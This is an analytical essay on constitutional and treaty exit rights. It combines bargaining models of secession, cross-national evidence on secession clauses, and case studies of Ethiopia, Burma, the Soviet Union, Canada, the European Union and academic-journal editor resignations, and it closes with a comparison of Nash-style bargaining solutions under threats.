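Suppose the union initially makes each bloc 5 units better off than independence would, and illegal secession would cost the periphery 3. If the two blocs' interests differ enough, the core can take a great deal. The outcome then depends on the constitution:

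| Constitution | Core takes | Core's gain over independence | Periphery's gain over independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto and no exit right | 8 | 13 | −3 |
| Free exit right | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Veto | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The periphery will join only if it has a veto or an exit right. It prefers the veto, but the core would rather concede the exit right, which makes exit a plausible compromise.

With a free exit right, the periphery might threaten to leave if the core takes anything. But if the core takes 4, the periphery is still 1 unit better off inside, so it has no reason to carry out the threat. Huysmans concludes that purely strategic exit threats should not work when everyone is fully informed. He also finds that a free exit right leads to more departures only in unions that could not have formed voluntarily.

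The two models agree, but they are not independent evidence, because both let the stronger side make the offers and both assume full information. Leventoglu and colleagues also assume that each state's behaviour can depend on its current situation but not on what happened before. They chose this restriction partly to keep their model comparable with Chen and Ordeshook's, and partly because regional governments change and may not follow through on their predecessors' plans.

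The restriction rules out the advance commitments that Schelling described. A region that had publicly bound itself to leave unless it got 9 might well get 9. The model therefore gives a good reason to doubt bluffs, but it is little help in judging commitments. The restriction also prevents State 1 from keeping a generous promise in order to preserve State 2's trust. In a long-lasting union, keeping such promises might make the exit right unnecessary.

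### Hidden information and misjudged threats

State 1 can offer 6.68 only because it knows exactly what leaving is worth to State 2, and State 2 accepts because it knows too. In Anesi's model, the government knows how much the minority would lose by seceding, but the minority's leader does not. When the majority's region is economically strong, secession hurts the minority more and the majority less, so the government has less reason to make a generous offer. The leader can therefore take a harsh offer as a sign that the minority would lose a lot by leaving.

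That gives weaker governments a reason to make harsh offers as well, and stronger ones a reason to make even harsher offers to distinguish themselves. The offers become so harsh that the minority refuses them. Once Anesi excludes implausible beliefs, the minority secedes in every equilibrium, even when both sides would have gained from staying together. Giving the leader a private estimate of the cost does not help unless the estimate is exact.

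This is an extreme result from a model with one offer and no second round of talks. In Anesi's version with full information, however, the minority stays whenever a deal could benefit both sides. Hidden information can turn a threat that nobody needs to carry out into a real break-up. Anesi proposes a constitutional minimum for what the government can offer. If the minimum at least equals what the minority expects to get by leaving, the government can no longer signal with harsh offers, and the country stays together. The majority may want this rule for its own benefit.

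Bordignon and Brusco, in *Optimal secession rules*, also find that hidden information makes a federation harder to hold together. Another drawback they raise is that a secession rule can weaken members' belief that the union will last, a belief that may benefit them. In the worked example, K is 1.5 with or without the right. If the right discouraged long-term investment, K would fall, but at p = 0.8 State 2 would still join unless K fell below 1.2. The right would therefore be worth having unless it destroyed more than 60% of the union's extra output.

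The states in the model also cannot distort their policies to strengthen their bargaining positions. Gradstein worries that real regions will do so, and suggests requiring a majority's consent for secession. If State 2 needed State 1's consent to leave, it would lose its protection and would again expect 9.6.

Evidence on misjudged threats comes from academic publishing. Commercial publishers own most journals, but a journal's reputation depends on editors who can resign. *Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026) examines the 57 mass resignations of editors that the website Retraction Watch recorded from 2015 to 2026. In its model, as in the federation, a fully informed owner gives way before anyone leaves if the threat is credible and the loss would outweigh the gain. Resignations happen when the owner cares more about its new policy than about the reputation it will lose, or when it underestimates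 the editors.

In 19 of the cases the dispute involved an editor's replacement, and no owner backed down after the board had resigned. At the *European Law Journal*, by contrast, a disputed appointment was withdrawn in 2018, before the board resigned. This fits the idea that exit threats work before anyone leaves, although a list of resignations omits most of the boards that got their way without resigning. Departures do happen, even among people who presumably know the theory. In July 2026 Elsevier declined to renew the contract of the chief editor of *Games and Economic Behavior*, a leading game theory journal, and the remaining editors and 58 of the 62 advisory editors resigned.

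### States are not single people

The model treats each state as a single person. Leventoglu and colleagues deliberately set aside the problem of how a state's members act together, but it affects both how credible a threat to leave is and whom the threat protects. Cumming's editors had to coordinate, because a new journal needs enough of the old board to move together and anyone who resigns early may end up alone. Among publisher-owned journals, boards with ties to a scholarly society were 43 percentage points more likely than others to launch or announce a successor. A region likewise needs leaders and institutions to organize a departure. Those leaders may gain votes by threatening to leave even when leaving would hurt most residents.

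At p = 0.8, State 2 accepts 6.68 while State 1 keeps 23.32. Real voters in State 2 might be angry enough at this split to leave even at a loss. Their anger could make the threat to leave more credible, and State 1 may offer more if it expects this. Otherwise, the union may break up over an offer that State 2 would accept in the model.

The model also cannot test Sunstein's argument that a right to leave damages public debate within a union, because its states only divide a quantity of goods. They never discuss what policy would be right or change their minds. State 2 also cannot use a dispute about a tobacco tax to obtain a railway, because there is only one thing to divide. The model does weaken Sunstein's claim that an exit right endangers unions, since it describes unions that could not exist without one.

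### When other safeguards can replace the right

Leventoglu and colleagues accept that other safeguards can serve the same purpose as an exit right. Equal representation in a senate, regional control of schools and transfers from richer to poorer regions can all even out influence or its results. In the model, these measures lower p. If they reduced it from 0.8 to 0.75, State 2 would expect 10.5 a period without an exit right, more than it would expect with one at 0.8. Sunstein's preference for such measures is therefore reasonable where they actually shift power, especially if the union is very productive.

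The exit right has the advantage where courts are weak, because State 2 does not need a judge to make the majority change its policy. It also covers grievances that the founders did not foresee, while a guarantee of religious autonomy covers only religion. Leventoglu and colleagues also argue that leaving is easier to reconcile with majority rule than special voting powers are, since a minority that leaves imposes nothing on those who remain. This is a fair description of leaving, but a less accurate one of having the right to leave, which lowers State 1's payoff by about 0.55 a period once the union exists, even though State 2 stays.

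However, a state would lose more by leaving than by tolerating minor abuses, so the right to leave deters only serious ones. The right also belongs to the state as a whole. A resident whose religious freedom is violated can go to court alone, but cannot secede without persuading a regional majority.

All these safeguards need some cooperation from the majority after the union has formed. A state that would break a promise about money might also ignore a court or rewrite the rules of the senate. State 2 can decide to leave without anyone's permission, which makes the right to leave seem more reliable, but the right protects State 2 only if State 1 then lets it go without heavy losses. In Chen and Ordeshook's model, a unit can leave safely only if the others do not expect one another to punish it.

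## Exit clauses and exit threats in Ethiopia, Canada and the European Union

Sunstein expected that a written right to leave would lead to constant threats to use it, while Leventoglu and colleagues' model predicts that it will lead to fairer treatment of politically weak members. Very few countries have such a right, so there are few places to test these predictions. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019), in *From Catalonia to California*, classified the world's constitutions from 1789 to 2015 and found that most do not mention secession and that most of the others forbid it.

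### What the constitutions contain

They sorted each constitution into one of four classes. A constitution counts as allowing secession if it lets any unit leave, even if only one unit has the right or that unit must first win a referendum. An explicit ban, such as the one in Myanmar's 2008 constitution, forbids any part of the country from ever leaving. Implicit bans are vaguer, such as the Spanish constitution's reference to the nation's "indissoluble unity" or the Maldives' requirement that two thirds of the national legislature approve any change of territory. The rest count as silent.

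In 2014, the constitutions of 127 of the 190 countries in the data did not mention secession, and 57 banned it, 25 of them explicitly. Only five allowed it: Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, St Kitts and Nevis, Sudan and Uzbekistan. That count is generous, because South Sudan had already left Sudan in 2011 and Uzbekistan's clause covers only one region of an authoritarian state. Leventoglu and colleagues count four, leaving out Sudan and Uzbekistan and adding Croatia. In Nevis, 62% of voters chose independence in 1998, short of the two thirds they needed.

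Ginsburg and Versteeg explain why such clauses are rare by looking at who would press for one in constitutional negotiations. The central government fears the threats that Sunstein described. Regional politicians who oppose independence don't want to give future rivals a cause. A region that could already stand alone may not need to bargain. The remaining regions are too weak to leave now but expect to grow stronger, and to get the clause they have to give up something else they want from the centre.

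### What followed

Ginsburg and Versteeg tested whether countries with a right to secede broke up more often by adding their classification to data that the political scientist Philip Roeder had compiled for 1900 to 2001. Roeder's data have one observation per year for each existing jurisdiction that could become a country, such as a Soviet republic or an overseas colony.

| Constitution | Observations | Departures | Departures per 100 observations |
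|---|---|---|---|
| Allows secession | 1,640 | 38 | 2.3 |
| Silent | 3,942 | 26 | 0.7 |
| Implicit ban | 1,911 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Explicit ban | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The gap widens after adjusting for political turmoil, cultural differences, earlier statehood and several other factors. With these adjustments, a jurisdiction was about eleven times less likely to leave under a constitution that did not mention secession than under one that allowed it, and about eight times less likely under one that implicitly banned it.

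The absence of recorded departures under explicit bans is weak evidence that bans prevent them. There are only 114 observations, so even at the rate for silent constitutions, the expected number of departures is less than one. Ukraine's constitution called Crimea an inseparable part of the country, but Russia took it in 2014. Ginsburg and Versteeg treat this case as unusual because Russian force decided it.

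They do not claim that a clause causes a country to break up. Countries tend to deal with secession in their constitutions when somebody might secede, just as cities with more crime can have more police because crime is a reason to hire them. Their account of who wants the clause makes its effect even harder to isolate. If the regions that obtain it are the ones that expect to grow stronger, more of them will leave later even if the clause has no effect.

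The 38 departures also amount to far fewer than 38 independent tests. The constitutions that allowed secession include those of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and the French constitution of 1958, which let member states leave the French Community that replaced part of the colonial empire. Many of the departures probably come from these three break-ups, in which one unit after another left within a few years. Revista IDEES counts about 30 new states since 1990, most of them from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

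Two other comparisons bear on Sunstein's fear that a right to secede would inflame ethnic and factional feeling. Among 283 regionally based ethnic groups in 2003, a right to secede was associated with slightly more support for secessionist movements, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In data on 256 secessionist conflicts, a right to secede was associated with less violence. Neither result suggests that the clauses inflamed such feeling much, although the same doubts about cause apply.

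The dataset doesn't record threats or concessions, which are central to the dispute. If a region won a railway by talking about independence and then stayed, the data would show that nothing happened there. The only evidence of such bargaining is in the history of particular countries.

### Why treaties have exit clauses

Governments that deny their regions a right to leave often reserve the right to leave the international agreements they sign. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 international agreements. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, points out that a large majority of the sample are agreements between two states, so the figure is a poor guide to unions with many members. Almost all the human rights agreements had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most clauses require six or twelve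 months' notice, and few require the departing state to give its reasons.

States do use these clauses. Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. The withdrawals were from only 191 of the 5,416 agreements counted, which suggests that a few treaties turned out badly and lost several members each.

One explanation for the difference between treaties and constitutions is that being able to leave a treaty helps governments manage the risk of a commitment that goes wrong. The notice period stops them from leaving overnight to escape a rule they are about to break. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock, 2020) describes earlier theories that exit clauses, especially those with long notice periods, may reduce free-riding in environmental agreements.

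States negotiating a treaty are already independent and, like the weaker state in the model, can refuse to join unless they are allowed to leave. Most regions never had that choice because they were already part of the country when its constitution was written. Unlike a region that secedes, a state that leaves a treaty takes no territory from the others, which can usually carry on without it.

Treaties also provide some clear examples of exit as leverage. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s. It took its funding with it, and it rejoined after pressing each body to change. (It has since left UNESCO and returned once more, and in 2025 it gave notice that it would leave again.)

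A larger example of exit as leverage came at the end of the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. The United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits, and ratified the new one as a single package. Developing countries then had to accept obligations that favoured American and European interests, or lose the old agreement's guarantees with the world's two largest markets. Every party had a right to withdraw, but only the strongest could gain much by using it, as in the 70–30 division.

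### Ethiopia

In 1991 rebel forces led by the Tigray People's Liberation Front overthrew Ethiopia's military government. Tigray is a northern region with about 6% of the population. The Oromo are the country's largest ethnic group but had long held little power in central government. Ginsburg and Versteeg report that the Front's leaders believed the Oromo would not join a transitional government without a right to secede, and that Leninist ideas about nationalities may also have influenced the leaders.

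This resembles the founding stage in the model, but the arrangement worked only briefly. The Oromo Liberation Front joined the transitional government in 1991 and left in 1992 in a dispute over regional elections, so it did not help finish the constitution that was meant to reassure its supporters.

Article 39 of Ethiopia's constitution, in force since 1995, gives every "Nation, Nationality and People" an unconditional right to self-determination, including secession. The group's legislative council must first approve a demand to secede by a two-thirds majority. The federal government then has up to three years to organize a referendum within the group. If a simple majority votes to leave, the federal government must transfer its powers to the council, and the two sides divide their assets as the law prescribes. The group does not have to show that anyone has mistreated it, and the rest of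 the country has no vote.

On paper, Ethiopia has almost exactly the right that Sunstein warned against. The procedure's weak point is its second step, which depends on the government the group wants to leave. No group has completed it. In 1994, when the right existed only in the transitional charter, leaders of the Somali region called for a referendum on self-determination, and the federal authorities removed them from office. Ginsburg and Versteeg conclude that political force rather than law has held Ethiopia together.

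The most severe test of the right to secede came in Tigray. After Tigrayan leaders lost control of the federal government in 2018, they held a regional election in 2020 that the federal authorities considered unlawful. A civil war began that November, lasted two years and, by some estimates, killed hundreds of thousands of people. Tigray's government never started the Article 39 procedure. The federal government had been prepared to fight after a dispute over a regional election, so it was unlikely to organize a referendum on independence. The right therefore gave Tigray neither a credible threat nor protection.

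A group's more modest right to form its own state within the federation has had more effect. Article 47 grants this right, although Ginsburg and Versteeg cite it as Ethiopia's secession clause. Skoutaris (2024) calls this internal secession, and observes that constitutions much less readily recognize a right to leave the country altogether. The Sidama, a large group in the south, demanded a state under Article 47, and in July 2019 activists threatened to declare one themselves because the referendum was overdue. Deadly clashes followed. The government held the vote that November, over 98% of voters supported the new state, and it came into being in 2020. Other southern groups soon obtained new states.

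The right of Ethiopia's regions to secede fits neither prediction. Regions have not used it to extract one concession after another, and it has not made the central government treat them fairly. The Sidama case looks like leverage, but the federal government could give way there without losing any territory. Both predictions depend on the models' assumption that the union will let a departing member go, and they fail when it will not.

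### Burma and the Soviet Union

Burma's 1947 constitution let most of its ethnic states leave after ten years, though not the Kachin or Karen states. The waiting period ended in 1958. By 1962 minority leaders were asking for a more federal system. The army took this for a secessionist movement, which was one of its reasons for seizing power that year. Minorities continued to demand a right to secede through decades of civil war. The constitutional right may have made ordinary requests for autonomy look more dangerous than they were. That would be some support for Sunstein, although the generals might well have seized power anyway.

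The right to secede in Article 72 of the 1977 Soviet constitution was useless as a threat for years, because any republic that tried to use it would have expected repression. When central control weakened and the Baltic republics moved towards independence, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev imposed economic sanctions. Ginsburg and Versteeg doubt that the clause directly contributed to the Soviet collapse, but think it may have helped make the process quick and peaceful. Yugoslavia had a similar clause and broke up in a long and very violent war. The clause did not produce decades of threats or a fair deal for the republics in either country.

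### Canada

The Canadian constitution does not mention secession, yet Quebec held referendums on sovereignty in 1980 and 1995. The separatists lost the second by about one percentage point. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court whether Quebec could legally secede unilaterally.

In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Quebec could not secede unilaterally. Under international law, a people may have a right to secede if it lives under colonial rule or foreign domination, and possibly if its own state denies it any meaningful self-government, but Quebec met none of these conditions. The Court also held, though neither side had asked it to, that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave in answer to a clear question, the other governments in the federation would have a constitutional duty to negotiate with Quebec.

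The duty to negotiate begins only after a clear vote, binds Quebec as well as the rest of Canada, and does not oblige anyone to reach an agreement. It is narrower than *Secession and Federalism in the United States* (Ryan 2017) suggests, which summarizes the Court's opinion as requiring the rest of Canada to do more about Quebec's grievances. If the talks failed, Quebec would still legally be a province. But the Court observed that foreign governments might be readier to recognize an independent Quebec if it had negotiated in good faith and the rest of Canada had been unreasonable. A successful referendum would therefore improve Quebec's position if the talks failed, though nobody could say by how much.

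The Clarity Act of 2000 specified part of the procedure. The House of Commons decides before a referendum whether the question is clear, and afterwards whether the majority is clear. The Act sets no percentage for a clear majority. It rules out questions that merely ask for a mandate to negotiate, and questions that combine independence with some continuing partnership, as the 1995 question did. Quebec's legislature responded with its own law, under which 50% plus one vote is enough.

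These rules make it harder to use secession in the way Sunstein feared. A premier who wants a tax exemption cannot produce a clear vote for independence on demand, and a vague question meant only to improve the premier's bargaining position would not create a duty to negotiate. Still, a province can gain a lot without any legal right. Within weeks of the 1995 referendum, the federal government had proposed a motion recognizing Quebec as a distinct society and a bill giving the province an effective veto over many constitutional amendments.

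Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry, is a more recent case. In March 2025 its premier, Danielle Smith, gave Prime Minister Mark Carney nine demands, most of them about federal limits on energy production. She said whoever won the coming election would have to deal with them within six months to avoid an "unprecedented national unity crisis". The day after Carney's party won, Smith's government introduced a bill to cut the number of signatures needed to force a referendum from roughly 600,000 to about 178,000.

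Smith said she wanted Alberta to remain in Canada. In Schelling's terms, her statement about what other Albertans might do was closer to a warning than a threat. But she was also making it easier for them to do it, which worked somewhat like a commitment because it gave part of the decision to people she did not control.

In November 2025 Carney and Smith signed a memorandum of understanding. Ottawa agreed not to proceed with a cap on oil and gas emissions and to suspend its clean electricity rules in Alberta. It also backed a new pipeline to the Pacific and offered to adjust the ban on oil tankers off northern British Columbia if the pipeline required it. In return, Alberta accepted a higher industrial carbon price and committed to a large carbon capture project. Smith had thus won at least part of several of her demands before the organizers of an independence petition were allowed to collect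 signatures.

It is hard to tell how much the talk of independence contributed. American tariffs had given Ottawa separate reasons to want an oil export route that avoided the United States, and Alberta had complained about most of these policies for years. The deal did not satisfy the separatists, who began collecting signatures in January 2026. A month earlier, a judge had found that their original question conflicted with the constitution, including the treaty rights of First Nations, but the province was already changing the law so that such proposals no longer had to comply. First Nations leaders opposed the campaign, and a province that left would take with it people who have separate agreements of their own.

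In Quebec, by contrast, the main pro-independence party, the Parti Québécois, began the 2026 election year promising a referendum by 2030. It wants independence for its own sake, so no concession from Ottawa would satisfy it, and Ottawa can only try to persuade the voters. The Coalition Avenir Québec, then in government, had spent years asking Ottawa for more control over immigration while refusing to hold a referendum on independence. Such a party can benefit from a separatist rival without making any threat, because Ottawa knows the rival might replace it in government.

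Canada's record partly fits the prediction of repeated threats, but no province has the written right to leave that was supposed to cause them. The threats have come in waves, usually when support for independence was high or a separatist party was close to power. Whether the concessions amounted to fairer treatment depends on how one judges the original complaints. Many Albertans think Ottawa corrected an injustice when it removed the emissions cap, while many other Canadians think it rewarded a province for making trouble.

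### The European Union

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since 2009, lets any member state leave. The state notifies the others and they negotiate the terms. Its membership ends after two years even without an agreement, unless all the governments involved extend the deadline. In *Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, Huysmans finds an "exit-voice logic" behind the clause, borrowing Hirschman's terms. A country that can be outvoted more often has less voice, and so more reason to want an exit.

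The United Kingdom made the only serious attempt to bargain with this right. In 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron promised to renegotiate the country's membership and then hold a referendum on whether to stay. After winning the 2015 election he sent the other governments his demands, and they agreed on a settlement in February 2016.

| Subject | What Cameron demanded | What the other governments conceded |
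|---|---|---|
| Migration | A four-year wait before workers from other member states could claim in-work benefits, and no child benefit for children abroad | A temporary brake, available for seven years, under which new arrivals' benefits would rise in stages over up to four years; child benefit adjusted to living costs where the child lived |
| Sovereignty | An end to Britain's commitment to "ever closer union", and a way for national parliaments to block laws | A statement that the commitment did not apply to Britain, and a procedure for parliaments holding 55% of the votes to stop a draft law unless it was changed |
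| The euro | Legal protection for countries outside the currency | Guarantees against discrimination and against paying for euro rescues, with a power to force further discussion but no veto |
| Competitiveness | A target for cutting the burden of regulation | A general commitment to reduce it |

The concessions were real but limited. The other governments would not give up the free movement of workers, which many British voters objected to most. Cameron had reason to accept what was offered because he wanted Britain to stay in the Union, and the other leaders knew that he did.

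Leaving the decision to the voters should have strengthened Cameron's position, because a prime minister who prefers to stay cannot credibly threaten to leave, but an electorate might do it. However, a negotiator who makes this kind of commitment cannot call it off once the other side has made concessions. Cameron campaigned to remain, but on 23 June 2016, 51.9% voted to leave. The February settlement was conditional on Britain staying, so it lapsed before any of it took effect.

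Unlike the stronger state in the model, the other governments did not know what it would take to keep Britain in, and the settlement they reached with Cameron had to be accepted by voters who had not negotiated it. It isn't clear that a somewhat better offer would have changed the result, since the settlement played little part in the campaign. Cameron had also promised the referendum partly to manage divisions within the Conservative Party and to hold off a rival party that wanted to leave, so it was never purely a bargaining tool.

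The written exit right did little to make the threat possible. In 1974 and 1975, when the treaties had no exit clause, an earlier British government renegotiated its membership terms and held a referendum on them in much the same way. In that referendum, 67% voted to stay.

Article 50 mattered more once Britain had voted to leave. The other governments refused to negotiate until Britain gave formal notice, which started the two-year negotiating period. Leaving without an agreement was more dangerous for Britain than for the rest of the Union, so the approaching deadline strengthened the Union's position. The clause also left the cost of departure to be settled in the talks. Ginsburg and Versteeg suggest that constitutions instead fix a high price in advance, such as repayment of a share of the national debt, so that regions have less reason to bluff about leaving.

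In 2018 the European Court of Justice considered whether a state that had given notice of leaving the Union could revoke it without the other states' consent. The Union's institutions raised an objection very like Sunstein's, that a government unhappy with the talks could revoke its notice and then give it again, which would restart the negotiating period and put pressure on the other states. The Court allowed states to revoke their notice, but only by an unequivocal and unconditional decision to remain.

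The European record does not fit the prediction of constant threats. Britain is the only member to have invoked Article 50, and governments with other grievances, such as Hungary's, have generally preferred to stay and block decisions that require unanimity. The record also offers little support for the prediction of fairer treatment. Britain won its largest concessions, the budget rebate of 1984 and the right to stay out of the euro, in negotiations where it held a veto, long before the treaties had an exit clause.

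## How bargaining rules turn the payoff from leaving into influence

Historical cases cannot show exactly how much influence a right to leave gives a member, because nobody can observe what that member would have received without it. A bargaining model gives an exact answer, but it depends on the bargaining rule. A better payoff from leaving always raises a party's share under Nash's rule, but under another rule that looks very similar, it makes no difference until it exceeds what the party would have received anyway.

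### Subtracting the payoff or using it as a floor

Suppose three equal groups, A, B and C, are dividing 120 units. If none could get anything alone, each would receive 40. Now suppose A could get 30 by leaving, while B and C would still get nothing without an agreement.

Nash's rule first gives A its 30, then divides the remaining 90 equally among all three, so A gets 60 and the others get 30 each. The alternative treats the 30 as a floor, the minimum that the agreement must give A. An equal division already gives A 40, so the floor has no effect and everyone gets 40.

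If A could get 50 by leaving, Nash's rule would divide the remaining 70 equally among the three, and A would end up with about 73. With a floor, A would get 50, because 40 would no longer be enough to keep A from leaving, and B and C would get 35 each.

| A's payoff from leaving | A's share, subtraction | B and C each, subtraction | A's share, floor | B and C each, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
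| 30 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 73.3 | 23.3 | 50 | 35 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 15 |

Both rules choose the three shares, a, b and c, that maximize a product. The subtraction rule maximizes (a − w)bc, where w is A's payoff from leaving. The floor rule maximizes abc, but considers only divisions in which a is at least w.

Both rules guarantee A at least what it could get by leaving. When A could get 30 units alone, the extra 20 it receives under subtraction therefore come entirely from its leverage.

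This leverage grows with the number of parties. Each extra unit A could get alone adds half a unit to its share when there are two parties and two thirds when there are three, because the resulting loss is spread over more parties. Among a thousand equal parties who would otherwise get 40 each, one that could get 30 alone would receive almost 70, and each of the others would lose about 0.03. The others might hardly notice a loss that small, but the losses would add up to a noticeable amount if several hundred parties had the same option.

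### When each rule makes sense

Ray and Vohra's *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Brown University working paper, 2024) compares the two formulas. The argument for subtraction rests on Nash's condition that the result should not depend on how anyone measures satisfaction. Adding 30 to every payoff A could receive, including its disagreement payoff (what it gets without a deal), only moves the zero point on A's scale. This should raise A's final payoff by 30 and leave the others' payoffs unchanged, which happens only if the rule subtracts the disagreement payoff.

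The floor rule can still satisfy this condition if the disagreement payoff, which is what a party has while nothing is settled and nobody has left, is distinct from what the party gets after leaving for good. A rule can then subtract the disagreement payoff and use the payoff from leaving as a floor.

The economists Binmore, Shaked and Sutton drew this distinction in 1989 and favoured the floor, based on experiments and a model in which two parties take turns making offers. According to Ray and Vohra, the three economists reasoned that a threat to leave is not credible when the deal is already worth more, an argument Huysmans later used against Sunstein. If A has an offer of 40, being able to get 30 elsewhere gives it no leverage.

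An earlier model, by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, supports subtraction in different circumstances. In this model, each round of talks carries a small risk of accidental collapse, which would leave everyone with their fallback payoffs. A party with a good fallback has less to fear from a collapse, so it can hold out and get better terms, even if it would never choose to leave. Britain's withdrawal talks were somewhat like this, because the Article 50 deadline could have ended Britain's membership without an agreement even if nobody wanted that.

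In a simulated negotiation, the designer decides which of these situations the delegates face. A good fallback is always valuable if the process may stop at any moment and impose the fallback payoffs, but if the talks end only when a delegate chooses to leave, the fallback matters only when leaving is better than the offer.

### When several parties can leave together

Ray and Vohra focus mainly on coalitions, groups of parties who could leave together. They prove that only one bargaining rule satisfies six conditions, most of them close to Nash's own. The rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their individual disagreement payoffs, but considers only divisions that no coalition would block. A coalition blocks a division if it could give every one of its members more by leaving. What a coalition could get by leaving therefore only limits which divisions the rule can choose,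 and is never subtracted when calculating the parties' gains.

One of their examples, rescaled, fits the division of 120 units. Suppose A and B could get 96 by leaving together, while C alone, or any other pair, would get nothing. An equal division gives A and B only 80 between them, so they would leave. If they could divide the 96 however they liked, an agreement would have to give them at least that much, and the best one gives A and B 48 each and C 24. If they could get only 70 by leaving, the option would have no effect, because the equal division already gives them 80. When the option is worth 96, a rule that first sets aside 48 each for A and B would divide the remaining 24 equally among all three, giving A and B 56 each and C 8.

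Ray and Vohra then ask how A and B would divide the 96, since the pair would have to bargain too. With equal positions they would split it evenly, so their only credible alternative is 48 each. C can now keep the union together by giving just one of them 48, because that partner would gain nothing by leaving. The rule gives one partner 48, and the other partner and C get 36 each. Compared with the previous division, C gains 12 units and the other partner loses 12.

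The rule does not subtract coalition payoffs because of what Ray and Vohra call the expansion axiom. If the rule can select the first of two divisions that no coalition would block, the axiom requires that it can still select the first after at least one enlargement of everyone's payoffs in both divisions, with the threats unchanged.

A rule that subtracts coalition payoffs can fail this test. Suppose three players can receive either (3, 3, 1) or (2, 2, 4), and the rule subtracts 1 from each of the first two players' payoffs to reflect what they could get as a pair. The products are then 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4, so the two divisions tie at 4. If all the payoffs double but the pair's alternative stays the same, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, and the rule now picks only the second division. Other enlargements also favor the second.

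Ray and Vohra consider the axiom weak because it adds something only when two divisions tie. But a defender of subtraction could reasonably reject it. When everything else has doubled, the pair's alternative is worth relatively less, so perhaps the third player should do better. The axiom states precisely what someone must accept to treat coalitions differently from individuals, but it doesn't show that everyone must accept it.

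The distinction matters for secession because a region is a coalition of people, though negotiators usually treat it as a single party. Suppose each of the three groups has ten members, and A's members could get 30 units only if all ten left together. If each group sends one delegate and the rule subtracts fallback payoffs, A gets 60, or 6 per member, while everyone else gets 3. If each of the thirty people has a delegate, nobody can get anything by leaving alone, and the 3 per member that A's members could get by leaving together is only a constraint. Everyone then gets 4. A's members therefore lose a third of their payoff when they negotiate as individuals, even though the people and their options are the same in both cases.

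A's members can also be less protected when they negotiate as individuals. Suppose its ten members could get 50 by leaving, or 5 each. The version in which coalitions bargain internally would require giving 5 to only one of them. That member would then refuse to leave, and the other nine would get slightly less than 4 each. A region that leaves by majority vote would be harder to buy off this way, because its government can take unwilling residents along.

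### Choosing what happens if the talks fail

Parties can often influence their own payoff from leaving, which we have so far treated as given, and how their departure affects others. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the original bargaining problem to situations in which threats can play a role.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes the procedure in two stages. Each party first declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and the two declarations determine the disagreement point. The parties then agree on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point. Since both can foresee the second stage, each chooses its declaration based on how it will affect the final division.

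Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units. If the first left in an orderly way, it would get 40 and the other would get 30. Based on those payoffs, Nash's rule would give them 55 and 45. But suppose the first could also block a shared port as it left, which would leave it with 30 and the other with nothing. Based on those payoffs, the rule would give them 65 and 35. The first party gains 10 units by announcing the more destructive exit, although carrying it out would leave it with 10 fewer units than an orderly exit.

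Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that when the parties can pay each other in money, the main theories of bargaining with threats all give the same solution. It is called the CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive. Let s be the largest total the two parties could earn together. Let d be the lead the first party could secure in an imaginary contest in which it tries to maximize its payoff minus the other's, and the other tries to minimize that difference. The first party receives (s + d)/2 and the second receives (s − d)/2.

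Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors who can each set up at a beach with 200 customers or at an airport with 80. The first vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Their combined earnings are highest, at 680 dollars, when the first vendor takes the beach and the second takes the airport.

In the imaginary contest both go to the beach, where the first earns 300 and the second 100, so d is 200. The values are therefore 440 and 240. The first vendor takes the beach, earns 600 and pays 160 to the second, who earns 80 at the airport. Each vendor would have gone to the beach anyway without a deal, so neither is doing anything sinister.

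The same formula rewards purely destructive abilities, a criticism the pseudonymous writer Diffractor makes in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*. In Diffractor's example, one party acquires an option that it doesn't care about but the other would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid. Cooperating produces no gain, so s is 0, but d is now 1,000. The party with the option receives 500 dollars and the other loses 500, even though the option is never used. Because just having such an option is profitable, everyone has a reason to invent new ways to hurt the others.

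If using the option would cost its owner 400 dollars, d would fall to 600 and the payment to 300. Kohlberg and Neyman study such costs in a version of the value for many parties. In one of their examples, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves. The regulator's position is worth about a quarter of what they produce. If two regulators must both approve, their positions together are worth 42%, but if either one's approval is enough, they are worth only 8.5%.

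A member whose departure would stop everyone else's work has much the same power as the single regulator. Punishment can reduce that power quickly. If the regulator faced a penalty worth half the lost output for refusing approval without good reason, its position would be worth about 6% of output.

A threat can make an agreement worse for its target than no negotiation. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies how agents in distant parts of the universe might cooperate without communicating. In one of its examples, two parties each get 3 if they both do what is best for themselves. This is an equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing only its own action. But the second party can choose an action that reduces its own payoff to 2 and the first party's to −3.

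| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equilibrium, no deal | 3 | 3 |
| Nash's rule, starting from that equilibrium | 4 | 4 |
| The threat, if carried out | −3 | 2 |
| Nash's rule, starting from the threat | 2.5 | 4.75 |

When the threat is the starting point, the first party gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining. The agreement counts as an improvement only because the baseline under Nash's rule is −3.

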